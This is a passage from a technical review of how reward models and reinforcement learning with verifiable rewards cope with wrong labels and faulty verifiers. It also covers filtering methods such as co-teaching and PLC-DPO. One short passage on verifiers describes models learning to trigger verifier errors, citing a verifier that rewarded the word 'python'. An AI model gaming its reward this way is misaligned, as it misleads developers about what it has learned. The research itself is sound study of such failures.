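exp(−*d*γ²/(5(2 + γ)))

where γ measures how tight the clusters are. This holds with high probability if the clusters are far enough apart and ε stays below one half by a margin that shrinks as *N* grows. The noise rate does not appear in the bound itself. It affects how many examples one needs, which grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors. Compared with clean labels, that means about 6 times as many examples at 30% noise, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%.

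The limit on the number of steps is essential because it keeps the loss within a constant factor of its starting value. The theorem therefore covers only the early-learning phase, before memorization becomes important. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak's theorem about clustered images has the same limitation.

Im and Li tested the theory by training models for two passes over statements that express or reject a particular attitude, such as a desire to remove safety precautions. For each statement, the model had to learn which of two answers fits the attitude. Models stayed accurate at higher noise rates when their representations of the two kinds of statement were farther apart. A version of Llama already trained to follow instructions had the widest separation and was the most robust to noise, while a smaller model ranked last on both.

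Pairs from real conversations rarely form two well-separated clusters. Im and Li chose these statements partly because their labels are cleaner than those in HH-RLHF, which let them control the noise. The results are therefore more useful for explaining why models can learn well-separated preferences despite noisy labels than for predicting what will happen on a typical preference dataset.

### Shortcuts that generalize and exceptions that don't

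Verhoeven and colleagues also examined what their reward models had memorized. They compared the probability that a model gives to the recorded choice when the pair was in its training set with the probability when it was not:

counterfactual memorization = average probability when trained on the pair − average probability when not trained on it

Each pair was in the training set of 20 of the 25 models and left out of the other five. A pair that fits a general rule has a high probability whether or not the model trained on it, so the difference between the two groups is small. The difference is large when a model can get the pair right only by remembering it. A small network was then trained to predict these differences from features of the two responses, such as their length and tone, to measure how much each feature contributed.

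Length was the clearest case of a shortcut that generalized. On unseen pairs, the models favored longer and more complex responses, even when a short one was better. They had to memorize the pairs in which the user preferred the shorter response. In some of the most strongly memorized pairs in PRISM, the chosen response was a single word.

Compliance followed the same pattern. The reward models easily learned to prefer responses that do what the user asks, but they usually had to memorize preferences for refusals. In PRISM, where the responses came from 21 language models, the reward models also learned to recognize the styles of the language models that users tended to like. They favored those styles in new pairs and memorized the cases where a usually popular language model had lost.

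Flattery fit the pattern less well. When only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question, the reward models did worse on unseen pairs, so they had to memorize these choices too. This is weak evidence, at least on these two datasets, against the idea that reward models learn this form of flattery as a general rule.

The features most closely associated with memorization had little to do with the quality of the response. One such feature in the Community Alignment dataset was the user's level of education. The models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with no more than secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics, and conclude that the models memorized an artifact of how the dataset was built.

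Another factor was the strength of the user's preference. After training on a pair, the models gave the preferred response a much higher probability if the preference was strong, but strength made little difference on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since a good model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorize only the difficult ones. For PRISM, however, their loss included a term that encouraged a larger score gap when the preference was stronger, which would raise these same probabilities. They saw a similar pattern in Community Alignment without that term, although there they had to estimate the strength of preference from prompts that several users had answered.

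Pairs that users disagreed about behaved differently from exceptions to a rule. The PRISM pairs with middling probabilities, both inside and outside the training set, often involved opinionated responses on controversial political topics. Different users probably chose opposite answers to similar prompts, which would keep the prediction near the actual split of opinion.

The two kinds of shortcut need different remedies. Stopping after one pass limits the memorization of exceptions but not the preference for length, which the model learns from what most pairs have in common. More passes don't correct that preference either. They teach the model that particular short responses won, but it still favors the longer response in a new pair. Held-out pairs from the same users and language models may not reveal the problem, so Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on groups of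 users or sources of responses that were absent from training.

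## Reinforcement learning on problems with wrong reference answers

A reward model learns from a fixed set of labeled pairs, but a language model trained on mathematics or programming using *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* learns from solutions it writes itself. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program called the verifier compares each final answer with a reference answer, which serves as the label. The verifier gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely.

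The most common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), rates each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the correct answer is 12, the reference wrongly says 15, and the model makes eight attempts. If two attempts arrive at 15, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Those two get an advantage of 1.73, while the other six get −0.58, including any that arrived at 12. If no attempt arrives at 15, all eight rewards and advantages are 0, so the wrong reference does not push the model in any direction.

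### Active and inactive wrong references

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference answer *active* if the model has some chance of producing it and *inactive* if it has none. In practice the difference is a matter of degree, because language models give almost any answer some probability, however small. In groups of eight attempts, an answer with a 1% probability appears in about 8% of groups, and one with a 10% probability in about 57%.

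Supervised training has no such condition. If we treat the final answer as a single choice and write *q* for the probability that the model gives the wrong reference answer, the supervised push toward that answer is the residual, 1 − *q*. With many attempts per problem, the average push under GRPO is √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

| Probability of the wrong answer | Push in supervised training | Push under GRPO |
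|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A classifier gets its largest gradients from the labels to which it assigns the lowest probability, which helps explain how Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST networks memorized nearly all of their random wrong labels. Under GRPO, a model may never learn a wrong reference answer that it never produces, but it can very quickly learn one that it already produces often.

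This also breaks a popular method of finding clean examples by keeping those with a small loss. Under GRPO, the loss is zero when all attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, so a small loss often means only that the problem gives no training signal. When Yang and colleagues selected problems this way with 50% active noise, average accuracy fell from 35.5% to 18.1%.

### Clean and mislabeled problems in one run

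Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, on 800 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. They gave between 10% and 90% of the problems wrong reference answers. For inactive noise, they used strings the model was unlikely to write.

Active noise was harder to create. Even if the model gave each of 400 wrong answers in half its attempts at that problem, there would be only a 21% chance of it producing all 400 at least once in one pass. Yang and colleagues therefore took the wrong references from the model's own incorrect attempts during training. This means the wrong reference for a problem may change from one pass to the next, so the noise differs somewhat from the fixed label noise in the image experiments.

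They took the most common of the eight answers as the model's prediction and compared it with the true answer. At 50% noise, accuracy on the clean and the mislabeled problems rose together at first, much as image classifiers at first predict the true class of mislabeled photographs. Later, accuracy kept improving on the clean problems but lagged behind on the mislabeled ones.

Yang and colleagues attribute the early rise to shared weights. A training step that makes correct solutions more likely on a clean problem tends to make them more likely on a mislabeled one too. Some of the rise may come from the model learning the expected answer format rather than getting better at mathematics.

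### The threshold for active noise

Their theorem compares the help from clean problems with the harm from active wrong references. Early in training, the correct answer to a mislabeled problem gains on the wrong one at a rate proportional to

γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n

Here ρ is the noise rate, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and mislabeled problems. The coupling γ measures how far a step toward the correct answer on a clean problem also moves the model toward the correct answer on a mislabeled one. The rate is zero at

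ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

If γ is 0.5 and the advantages are equally large, the threshold ρ_c is 0.5/1.5, or one third. With both advantages set to 1, the rate at 20% noise is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the correct answers gain. At 50% noise it is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so the wrong answers gain. With inactive noise, G_n is zero and the threshold is 100%.

The theorem treats G_c and G_n as constant, so it does not explain why the two groups later diverge. A plausible reason is that G_c shrinks, since the advantages for a clean problem are zero once the model solves it on all eight attempts. If G_c fell to a fifth of G_n in the example, the threshold would drop from 33% to 9%, and a run with 20% noise would exceed it. Clean photographs lose influence on an image classifier in much the same way.

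The theorem also assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong reference, which is often false for hard problems with a tempting wrong answer. Yang and colleagues report no measured value of γ, so nobody can use the formula to predict how much noise a particular run will tolerate.

### Online label refinement

Yang and colleagues used the early rise to correct references during training. On every pass, their method, *online label refinement*, records the most common answer to each problem and the share of attempts that gave it. After about five passes, it starts replacing a problem's reference with the current most common answer if two conditions hold. That answer must also be the most common one over the problem's history, and a straight line fitted to the recorded shares must rise by more than 0.05 per pass.

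For example, shares of 3/8, 3/8, 4/8, 5/8 and 5/8 give a slope of 0.075, which is enough. If the model gives the same answer to a problem on all eight attempts from the start, the slope is zero and the reference answer stays. If that reference is wrong, it does little harm, because no attempt matches it.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

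| Noise rate | Inactive noise, GRPO | Inactive, with refinement | Active noise, GRPO | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Without refinement, training with 90% active noise left the model worse than before, while with 90% inactive noise it still gained more than 11 points from only 80 usable problems. These results fit the distinction between active and inactive noise well. The collapse between 70% and 90% active noise also looks like a threshold, though a benchmark average only indirectly reflects what happened on the training problems.

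In the runs at 50% noise, the most common answer was correct for more than 90% of the problems the method selected. But the gains depend heavily on the settings. With active noise, a minimum slope of 0.05 gave 41.9%, while 0.025 gave 35.4% and 0.075 gave 36.8%. Such a narrow peak suggests that part of the improvement comes from luck or tuning. On a model twice the size, refinement added only 1.2 points with active noise and 0.3 with inactive noise.

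The method also relies on the model's most common answer being correct, which it sometimes is not. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) trained a model with its own most common answers as the only references. Accuracy rose, then fell rapidly as those answers became less reliable. Leaving out the wrong answers stabilized the run. Online label refinement limits this risk by keeping the given reference unless the evidence for another answer is strong. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, training on majority answers alone averaged 36.9%, well below refinement at 50% noise of either kind.

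### Wrong references that are really wrong

Earlier researchers reported that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong references as from correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of the supposedly wrong references in one such dataset and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one recorded. In other cases, the software failed to recognize the same answer in a different format.

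They had GPT-5 Pro list all the correct answers to each problem, then compared the "wrong" references with these lists, using a symbolic checker and then GPT-5 as a judge. This removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. A manual check of 100 examples found no mistakes by the judge, which puts its error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with wrong reference answers and, for comparison, on clean ones. When every reference was wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with clean data on the benchmark MATH-500, 8.5 points lower on the AMC competitions, and 10.0 points lower on AIME, a harder competition. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Even with 10% of the references wrong, accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points, and the drop grew gradually to 9.8 points as the noise rate rose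 to 100%.

These wrong references came from the base model's own mistakes, so many of them were active. The model received 149% more reward on them than on the correct references. This is one of the clearest cases where wrong labels are easier to fit than correct ones.

Using random numbers as references did even more damage, pushing accuracy below that of the untrained model. This result fits poorly with the idea that improbable references merely waste attempts. One possible explanation is that attempts sometimes match a random number by luck. When one of 16 attempts matches, its advantage is 3.87, so a few lucky guesses can dominate a training step.

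At 50% noise, Zhu and Kang also tried five variants of GRPO: Dr. GRPO, TIS, DAPO, SAPO and PGFC. The first four remove biases from the update, skip problems on which all attempts earn the same reward, or limit how far one step can change the model. PGFC corrects the rewards for a known noise rate, which Zhu and Kang set to the true rate. No variant beat plain GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks at once, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. PGFC assumes that reward errors are random, but a wrong reference answer causes the same error every time the problem comes up.

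On AIME, accuracy began to collapse after 400 steps in the runs with 50% noise, under plain GRPO and every variant, while the clean run kept improving. AIME 2024 and 2025 together have only 60 problems, so a ten-point change is six problems, but chance is a less likely explanation because the variants all declined.

Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries and corrected the 62% that had errors. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion weights, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

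In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result. They replaced reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer and found that Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70% noise. The two results can both hold, because a model can improve on its starting point and still finish well below one trained on clean data. Llama models began to do worse at 50% noise. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast at every noise rate, which is the closest these experiments come to the memorization seen in classifiers.

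### A verifier that favors wrong solutions

A verifier can also make mistakes when the reference is correct. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe it with two numbers: the true-positive rate, which is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong solutions it accepts. Their difference is called *J*. If *p* is the probability that the model writes a wrong solution and *s* is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in their simplest model *p* changes at a speed proportional to

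−*J* *p*²(1 − *p*)² / *s*

Wrong solutions become rarer when *J* is positive and more common when it is negative. Rad and colleagues tested this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, which solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
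| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Training with a verifier only slightly worse than chance destroyed almost all of the model's ability. When *J* is above zero, the theory predicts that noise slows learning without changing its final result. The runs lasted only two passes, so they do not test that prediction.

Rad and colleagues drew the verifier's errors independently for each attempt, and such errors tend to average out. Errors also averaged out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), where the verifier sometimes reversed its verdicts on all attempts at a problem, with a new random draw each time the problem came up. Average results stayed within about one point of clean training at up to 20% noise and about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at noise levels of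 40% and above.

A wrong reference, by contrast, never accepts a correct solution to its problem. If it accepts a share *f* of incorrect solutions, *J* for that problem is −*f*, which is negative for an active reference and zero for an inactive one. Over a whole dataset with otherwise perfect checking, *J* is (1 − ρ) − ρ*f*, which reaches zero at a noise rate of 1/(1 + *f*), or 80% when *f* = 0.25. The formula of Yang and colleagues gives the same threshold if γ is 1 and G_n is *f* times G_c.

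A positive average does not guarantee safety, though. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and conclude that verifier errors do the most harm when the model can learn to trigger them. In one arithmetic experiment they cite, the verifier wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier.

### After the decline

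Accuracy did not recover from a noise-induced decline in any of these runs. In Zhu and Kang's run with only wrong references, accuracy peaked around step 200, then declined, and had not improved by the end of training, about 450 steps later. With 64 problems per step, the peak came after about one pass through the data, as it did for the reward models trained on PRISM and Community Alignment. The run lasted only three passes, so it is weak evidence about whether accuracy would recover after hundreds.

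Training longer may help less here than in image classification. A correctly labeled photograph keeps pushing the network toward the true class, even when the network gives that class a low probability. But a correct reference, like a wrong one, has no effect if the model stops producing the matching answer. Zhu and Kang found signs of this loss. Given several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong references had a solve rate up to 6.1 percentage points lower than the model they had started from.

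## Finding and correcting wrong labels from the order of learning

During the early-learning phase, a network predicts the true class of many mislabeled examples, so it gives their assigned labels a low probability, which makes the loss high. If the network gives a photograph a 90% probability of "dog" and a 1% probability of "truck", the loss is 0.1 when the label is "dog" and 4.6 when it is "truck". Practitioners can compute these losses without knowing the true labels, so they can rank a training set by loss, treat the examples with the highest loss as suspect and train on the rest. This technique is called small-loss selection.

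### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, built a training procedure on this idea. It uses two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, and repeats three steps for every batch of 128 examples:

1. Each network computes its loss on every example in the batch.
2. Each network selects the examples with the lowest loss.
3. The networks exchange selections, and each one trains only on the examples that the other selected.

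The share of each batch that a network leaves out grows over the first ten epochs:

share left out at epoch *T* = noise rate × min(*T*/10, 1)

When 20% of the labels are wrong, each network leaves out about 2% of the batch at first, 10% around epoch 5, and 20% from epoch 10 onward. The networks keep nearly every example early on because the losses barely distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. By the time the networks could memorize many wrong labels, the share of examples they leave out matches the share of wrong labels.

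If a single network selected its own training examples, it would reinforce its own mistakes. When it selects a photograph of a dog labeled "truck" and trains on it, its loss on that photograph falls, which makes it more likely to select the photograph again. A second network with different starting weights makes partly different mistakes, so it may have a high loss on the same photograph and leave it out.

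Han and colleagues compared the two designs on MNIST, using a version of MentorNet, an earlier method, as the single network. The table shows average test accuracy over the last ten of 200 epochs.

| Noise | Ordinary training | One network selecting for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, evenly spread | 94.05% | 96.70% | 97.25% |
| 50%, evenly spread | 66.05% | 90.05% | 91.32% |
| 45%, pair noise | 56.52% | 80.88% | 87.63% |

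Most of the improvement comes from selection itself. The second network adds about one percentage point when the noise is evenly spread, but almost seven under pair noise, where 55% of a class has the correct label and the other 45% all have the same wrong one. A network can easily start to learn such a wrong label, so adding a second network helps more.

### What the filter discards

If a batch of 100 examples contains 20 wrong labels, dropping the 20 examples with the highest loss might remove 15 mislabeled examples and 5 hard clean ones. Of the remaining 80 labels, 5 would be wrong, so the noise rate would fall from 20% to about 6%.

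The filter has discarded only 5 of the batch's 80 clean examples, but if the batch contained just 10 hard ones, it has discarded half of those. The networks fit rare and difficult examples late, as they do mislabeled ones, and the loss on them is high until then. Because the networks don't train on the discarded examples, the loss on these stays high and the filter will probably discard them again in the next epoch.

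Meanwhile, the networks fit the 5 wrong labels that got through, so those labels look more and more like correct ones. They also tend to be more damaging than other wrong labels, since Yuan, Feng and colleagues found that the wrong labels a network learns earliest do the most harm.

### Second-split forgetting

A rare clean example and a mislabeled one may both be learned late, but the rest of the data contradicts only the mislabeled one. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, use this difference to tell them apart. They divide the training set into two random halves and train a network on the first half until it fits every label, including the wrong ones. They then continue training it on the second half alone and check after each epoch which first-half labels it still predicts. An example's forgetting time is the epoch from which the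 network never predicts its label again.

If the model learned from the first half to call a particular dog a "truck", training on the second half soon pulls the prediction back to "dog", because the second half contains many similar dogs with correct labels. An unusual truck has few similar examples in the second half, so training there has little effect on its prediction. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, in which the classifier forgets mislabeled examples quickly but eventually forgets rare ones too. One therefore has to check after the classifier has forgotten the mislabeled examples and before it forgets the rare ones.

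They tested the method with 10% random wrong labels. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabeled example looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch from which the network always predicts the label | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 |
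| Number of first-half epochs with the label predicted | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Total confidence in the label over the first half | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
| Forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

In Maini and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, counting the epochs in which the network predicted an image's label worked better than forgetting time, although they write that forgetting time outperforms the alternatives on every dataset. The better evidence for forgetting time comes from the effect of removing the images it selects. On CIFAR-10 without added noise, removing the soonest forgotten images reduced test accuracy less than removing images at random, while removing the images learned last reduced it more. With wrong labels in the data, removing the soonest forgotten images raised accuracy.

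When Maini and colleagues built classes out of subgroups of 32 to 500 images, learning time depended strongly on the size of the subgroup, but forgetting time hardly did. An example that the network learns late is probably mislabeled if the network also forgets it quickly, and more likely to be rare if the network forgets it slowly.

The method can also flag correct labels as wrong. When a network was trained to tell horses from airplanes, the first images it forgot included horses against blue skies and airplanes on green backgrounds. The network had relied on the background, and training on the second half of the data strengthened that shortcut. Conversely, the method should miss systematic errors. If annotators label most poodles "cat" in both halves, training on the second half reinforces the error instead of making the network forget it.

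The result also depends on the learning rate in the second stage. With a very low rate, the network can learn the second half without forgetting the first, while with a very high rate it may forget everything. Maini and colleagues recommend a rate similar to that of the first stage.

### Image data in 2025 and 2026

Recent image methods use the whole history of an example's predictions instead of its current loss. *ChronoSelect*, by Wang and colleagues, stores four running averages of the predictions for each image, ranging from early in training to recent. It classifies an image as clean if the loss falls from each average to the next and the predictions for two altered copies of the image match at every stage. If the loss falls but the copies' predictions differ, it classifies the image as a boundary case. It classifies all other images as noisy.

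On CIFAR-10 with 20% instance-dependent noise, training on every label gave 83.5% accuracy, and training only on the clean group gave 94.1%. Adding the noisy images without their labels raised this to 94.7%. Adding the boundary images, which a strict filter would throw away, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels raised it to 96.8%.

But progress on these benchmarks has nearly stopped. In six tests with instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the test accuracy of *ChronoSelect* ranged from 0.2 points below to 0.3 points above that of DISC, a method from 2023. Test accuracy does not measure what share of the wrong labels a method finds.

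Hard images are still difficult to separate from mislabeled ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two moles that illustrate this difficulty.

### Reward models that filter each other's data

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, adapted co-teaching to preference pairs. They first trained a reward model on part of HH-RLHF for several passes and recorded each pair's loss and whether the model ranked it correctly. They describe three groups:

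- Robust pairs have a low average loss.
- Non-robust pairs have a high loss and low accuracy. In one, the annotator preferred instructions for stealing a neighbor's jewelry to a response that did not give any.
- Ambiguous pairs have a loss that varies widely between passes, and the model ranks them correctly about half the time. In one, both responses explain how to make pizza.

A reward model trained only on robust pairs produced a better chatbot than one trained on the whole dataset, as judged by GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues defined the robust group as the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, the non-robust group as the half with the highest, and the ambiguous group as the half with the most variable loss. The non-robust group would therefore contain half of the pairs even if every label were correct, so the group sizes don't show how many labels are wrong.

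In Zhang and colleagues' method, *collaborative reward modeling*, each of two reward models selects the low-loss pairs that the other trains on in every batch, a step called peer review. The models leave out 20% of each batch, or 30% when 40% of the labels are flipped. Before each pass, the method also sorts the pairs from easy to hard, based on the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses. The sorting is meant to keep the two models at a similar level. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench after training on HH-RLHF with randomly flipped labels.

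| Training method | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model filtering its own data | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Sorting without peer review | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Peer review without sorting | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Peer review and sorting | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

At 40% noise, sorting alone provides about seven of the ten points gained, so much of the benefit does not require identifying wrong labels. On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF itself, the full method gained only 1.1 points at that noise rate.

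Collaborative training also detects flipped labels only slightly better than ordinary reward model training does. With 40% of the labels flipped, 83% of the pairs with the highest losses under collaborative training had flipped labels, compared with 78% under ordinary training. Dropping the 40 highest-loss pairs out of 100 would leave about 7 wrong labels among the remaining 60, instead of about 9 with ordinary training.

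The filter may discard useful hard pairs here too. At 40% noise, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning comparisons rose from 72.5% to 86.2%, but accuracy on its hard chat comparisons fell from 44.1% to 34.9%, well below chance.

### Flipping and softening preference labels

Discarding a wrong preference label wastes information, because a comparison has only two outcomes and reversing a wrong label makes it right. Iterative data smoothing and online label refinement correct labels instead of discarding examples. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried a simpler correction for reward models in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses.

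For about 25% of the pairs the average gap was negative, meaning the models favored the rejected response even though they had trained on the opposite label. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gap, 54.4% of those with a gap near zero, and 16.4% of those with the most negative gap.

Reward models trained only on the 20% of pairs with the lowest averages did worse than guessing on the validation set. After Wang and colleagues flipped those labels, the same pairs became useful training data. They also found that label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with a slightly lower number, helped even on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences. On those pairs, an ordinary reward model's training loss quickly fell to zero because the model learned superficial patterns.

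Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, make the correction while the chatbot trains. Their method extends direct preference optimization and treats each pair as a mixture of three cases. A clean pair pulls the chatbot toward the recorded choice, a flipped pair pulls it toward the other response, and a tie discourages a large gap between them. The evidence is the *margin*, the chatbot's implicit score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The method standardizes it:

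*z* = (margin − running average of margins) / running standard deviation

In the main experiments, and assuming equal starting weights, the three cases have weights proportional to

clean: exp(*z*/0.55)  flipped: exp(−*z*/0.55)  tie: exp(−|*z*|/1.15)

At *z* = −1, these are 2%, 91% and 6%. The method then mixes in some of the ordinary loss, using more of it when no case clearly dominates. At full strength, about 70% of the final weight in this example goes to the reversed label and 26% to the recorded one.

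Because *z* compares a pair's margin with the average margin, the method can reverse a label even when the chatbot scores the chosen response higher. For example, if the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has a *z* of −1. This may help explain why "flipped" was the leading case for 26% of pairs in an experiment where Cho and colleagues had reversed only 5% of the labels, all on hard pairs.

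The method even gave those reversed pairs less "flipped" weight than the others. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale as the forgetting scores, it scored 0.29 for picking them out at 5% noise, 0.49 at 20% and 0.59 at 30%. In a separate test with 20% of labels flipped, it scored 0.73.

PLC-DPO still produced better chatbots on average. Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won 60.5% of comparisons against ordinary direct preference optimization, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. Most of the benefit came with noisy data. On two fairly clean datasets its win rate was about 50%, but it rose to 72.3% and 69.5% after Cho and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels. ROPO, which filters noisy pairs and reduces their weight, reached 69.3% and 68.7% on the same data, so reversing labels worked only slightly better than filtering and down-weighting them.

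### Minority preferences

In preference data, these methods can mistake an honest minority choice for a labeling error. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the same kind, and annotators chose the detailed response in 700 and the brief one in 300. A reward model that has learned this split perfectly has a loss of 0.36 on each majority choice and 1.20 on each minority choice.

If the detailed response is preferred in 700 of 1,000 comparisons and every label is correct, a filter that drops the 20% with the highest loss removes 200 of the 300 minority choices. The detailed response is then preferred in 87.5% of the remaining comparisons. Dropping 30% removes all 300 minority choices, and the model learns that everyone prefers detail. Flipping those 300 labels has the same effect.

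None of the three preference methods includes a test of whose choices it removes or reverses. Zhang and colleagues state that their work does not involve fairness, and they report no results by group. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova found that, in one dataset, reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with no more than secondary education, so a loss-based filter would probably discard more of those users' choices.

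Cho and colleagues come closest to a test with MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. The average tie weight was 0.081 when annotators agreed, 0.090 when they were split, and 0.100 when most chose a tie. These averages are in the right order and the differences are statistically significant, but the differences are far too small to protect minority choices in practice. Cho and colleagues also don't report how often the method reversed a minority choice.

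A related objection is that these methods favor labels that agree with the model's existing predictions. The poor result for a reward model that filters its own data shows that this is a real problem, and peer review reduces it. But two models that start from the same language model and learn from the same labels will share many biases. If both favor long responses, both will have a high loss when the annotator prefers a short one. In one of the non-robust pairs in HH-RLHF, for example, a new cat owner asked what to buy, and the annotator preferred a response that asked a brief question over one that gave a long answer. Pairing two 3-billion-weight reward models from different families raised accuracy slightly, from about 77.5% to 78.8%.

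Cho and colleagues checked PLC-DPO against an outside reward model, which disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a clean dataset. PLC-DPO's "flipped" weight predicted these disagreements with a score of 0.78. This is evidence that the chatbot was not just repeating its own early mistakes, although the outside model may share its biases. The outside model also came from the same series as the model that judged most of the win rates. On one benchmark of 80 prompts, PLC-DPO's win rate was 77% under that judge and 61% under Claude Sonnet 4.6.

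### How long the early phase must last

Small-loss selection works only while the network has learned more from clean examples than it has memorized from mislabeled ones. Co-teaching's ten-epoch schedule suits a network like the one Baygorrea and Gomes trained on MNIST, which began to memorize around epoch 10. It would be far too slow for reward models, which memorize many pairs after a single pass.

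The preference methods therefore act sooner. Collaborative reward modeling filters from the first batch, when the models' judgments are least reliable, and continues for two passes. PLC-DPO trains for only one pass and starts correcting labels after the first 7% of it. Starting after 30% instead slightly improved its results on data with 20% flipped labels, so the exact starting point does not seem to matter much.

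The vote among ten reward models also has to happen before the models memorize the labels. Each model had trained on the pairs it later evaluated, so with enough passes over the data, all ten would have memorized the labels and agreed with nearly every one. Having each model evaluate only pairs it had not trained on would avoid this. Second-split forgetting doesn't need an early phase, because it begins after the network has memorized everything.

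### Who supplies the trusted labels

Co-teaching requires the noise rate as an input. Han and colleagues assume this rate is known or can be estimated with a validation set. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data. That is about 8,000 of the 161,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF, though 400 would be enough to estimate a noise rate of 25% to within about four percentage points.

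The estimated noise rate depends on whose judgment counts as correct. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons. If the researchers relabeled the sample, they would put the noise rate at about 37%, but an unknown part of that would be disagreement rather than mistakes. Dropping a share of the data equal to the noise rate is also not always best. With 40% of labels flipped, collaborative reward modeling reached 74.4% on RewardBench when it dropped 30% of each batch, but 69.8% when it dropped 40%.

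The choice of validation labels can also affect which method appears better. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, ordinary reward models did better than corrected ones on the original validation labels, but the corrected models were more stable and did better overall on labels from GPT-4. They conclude that the ordinary models had overfitted to noise. This is plausible, but the same result could appear if GPT-4 and the corrected models shared preferences that the annotators did not. Distinguishing these explanations would require validation pairs judged by several intended users.
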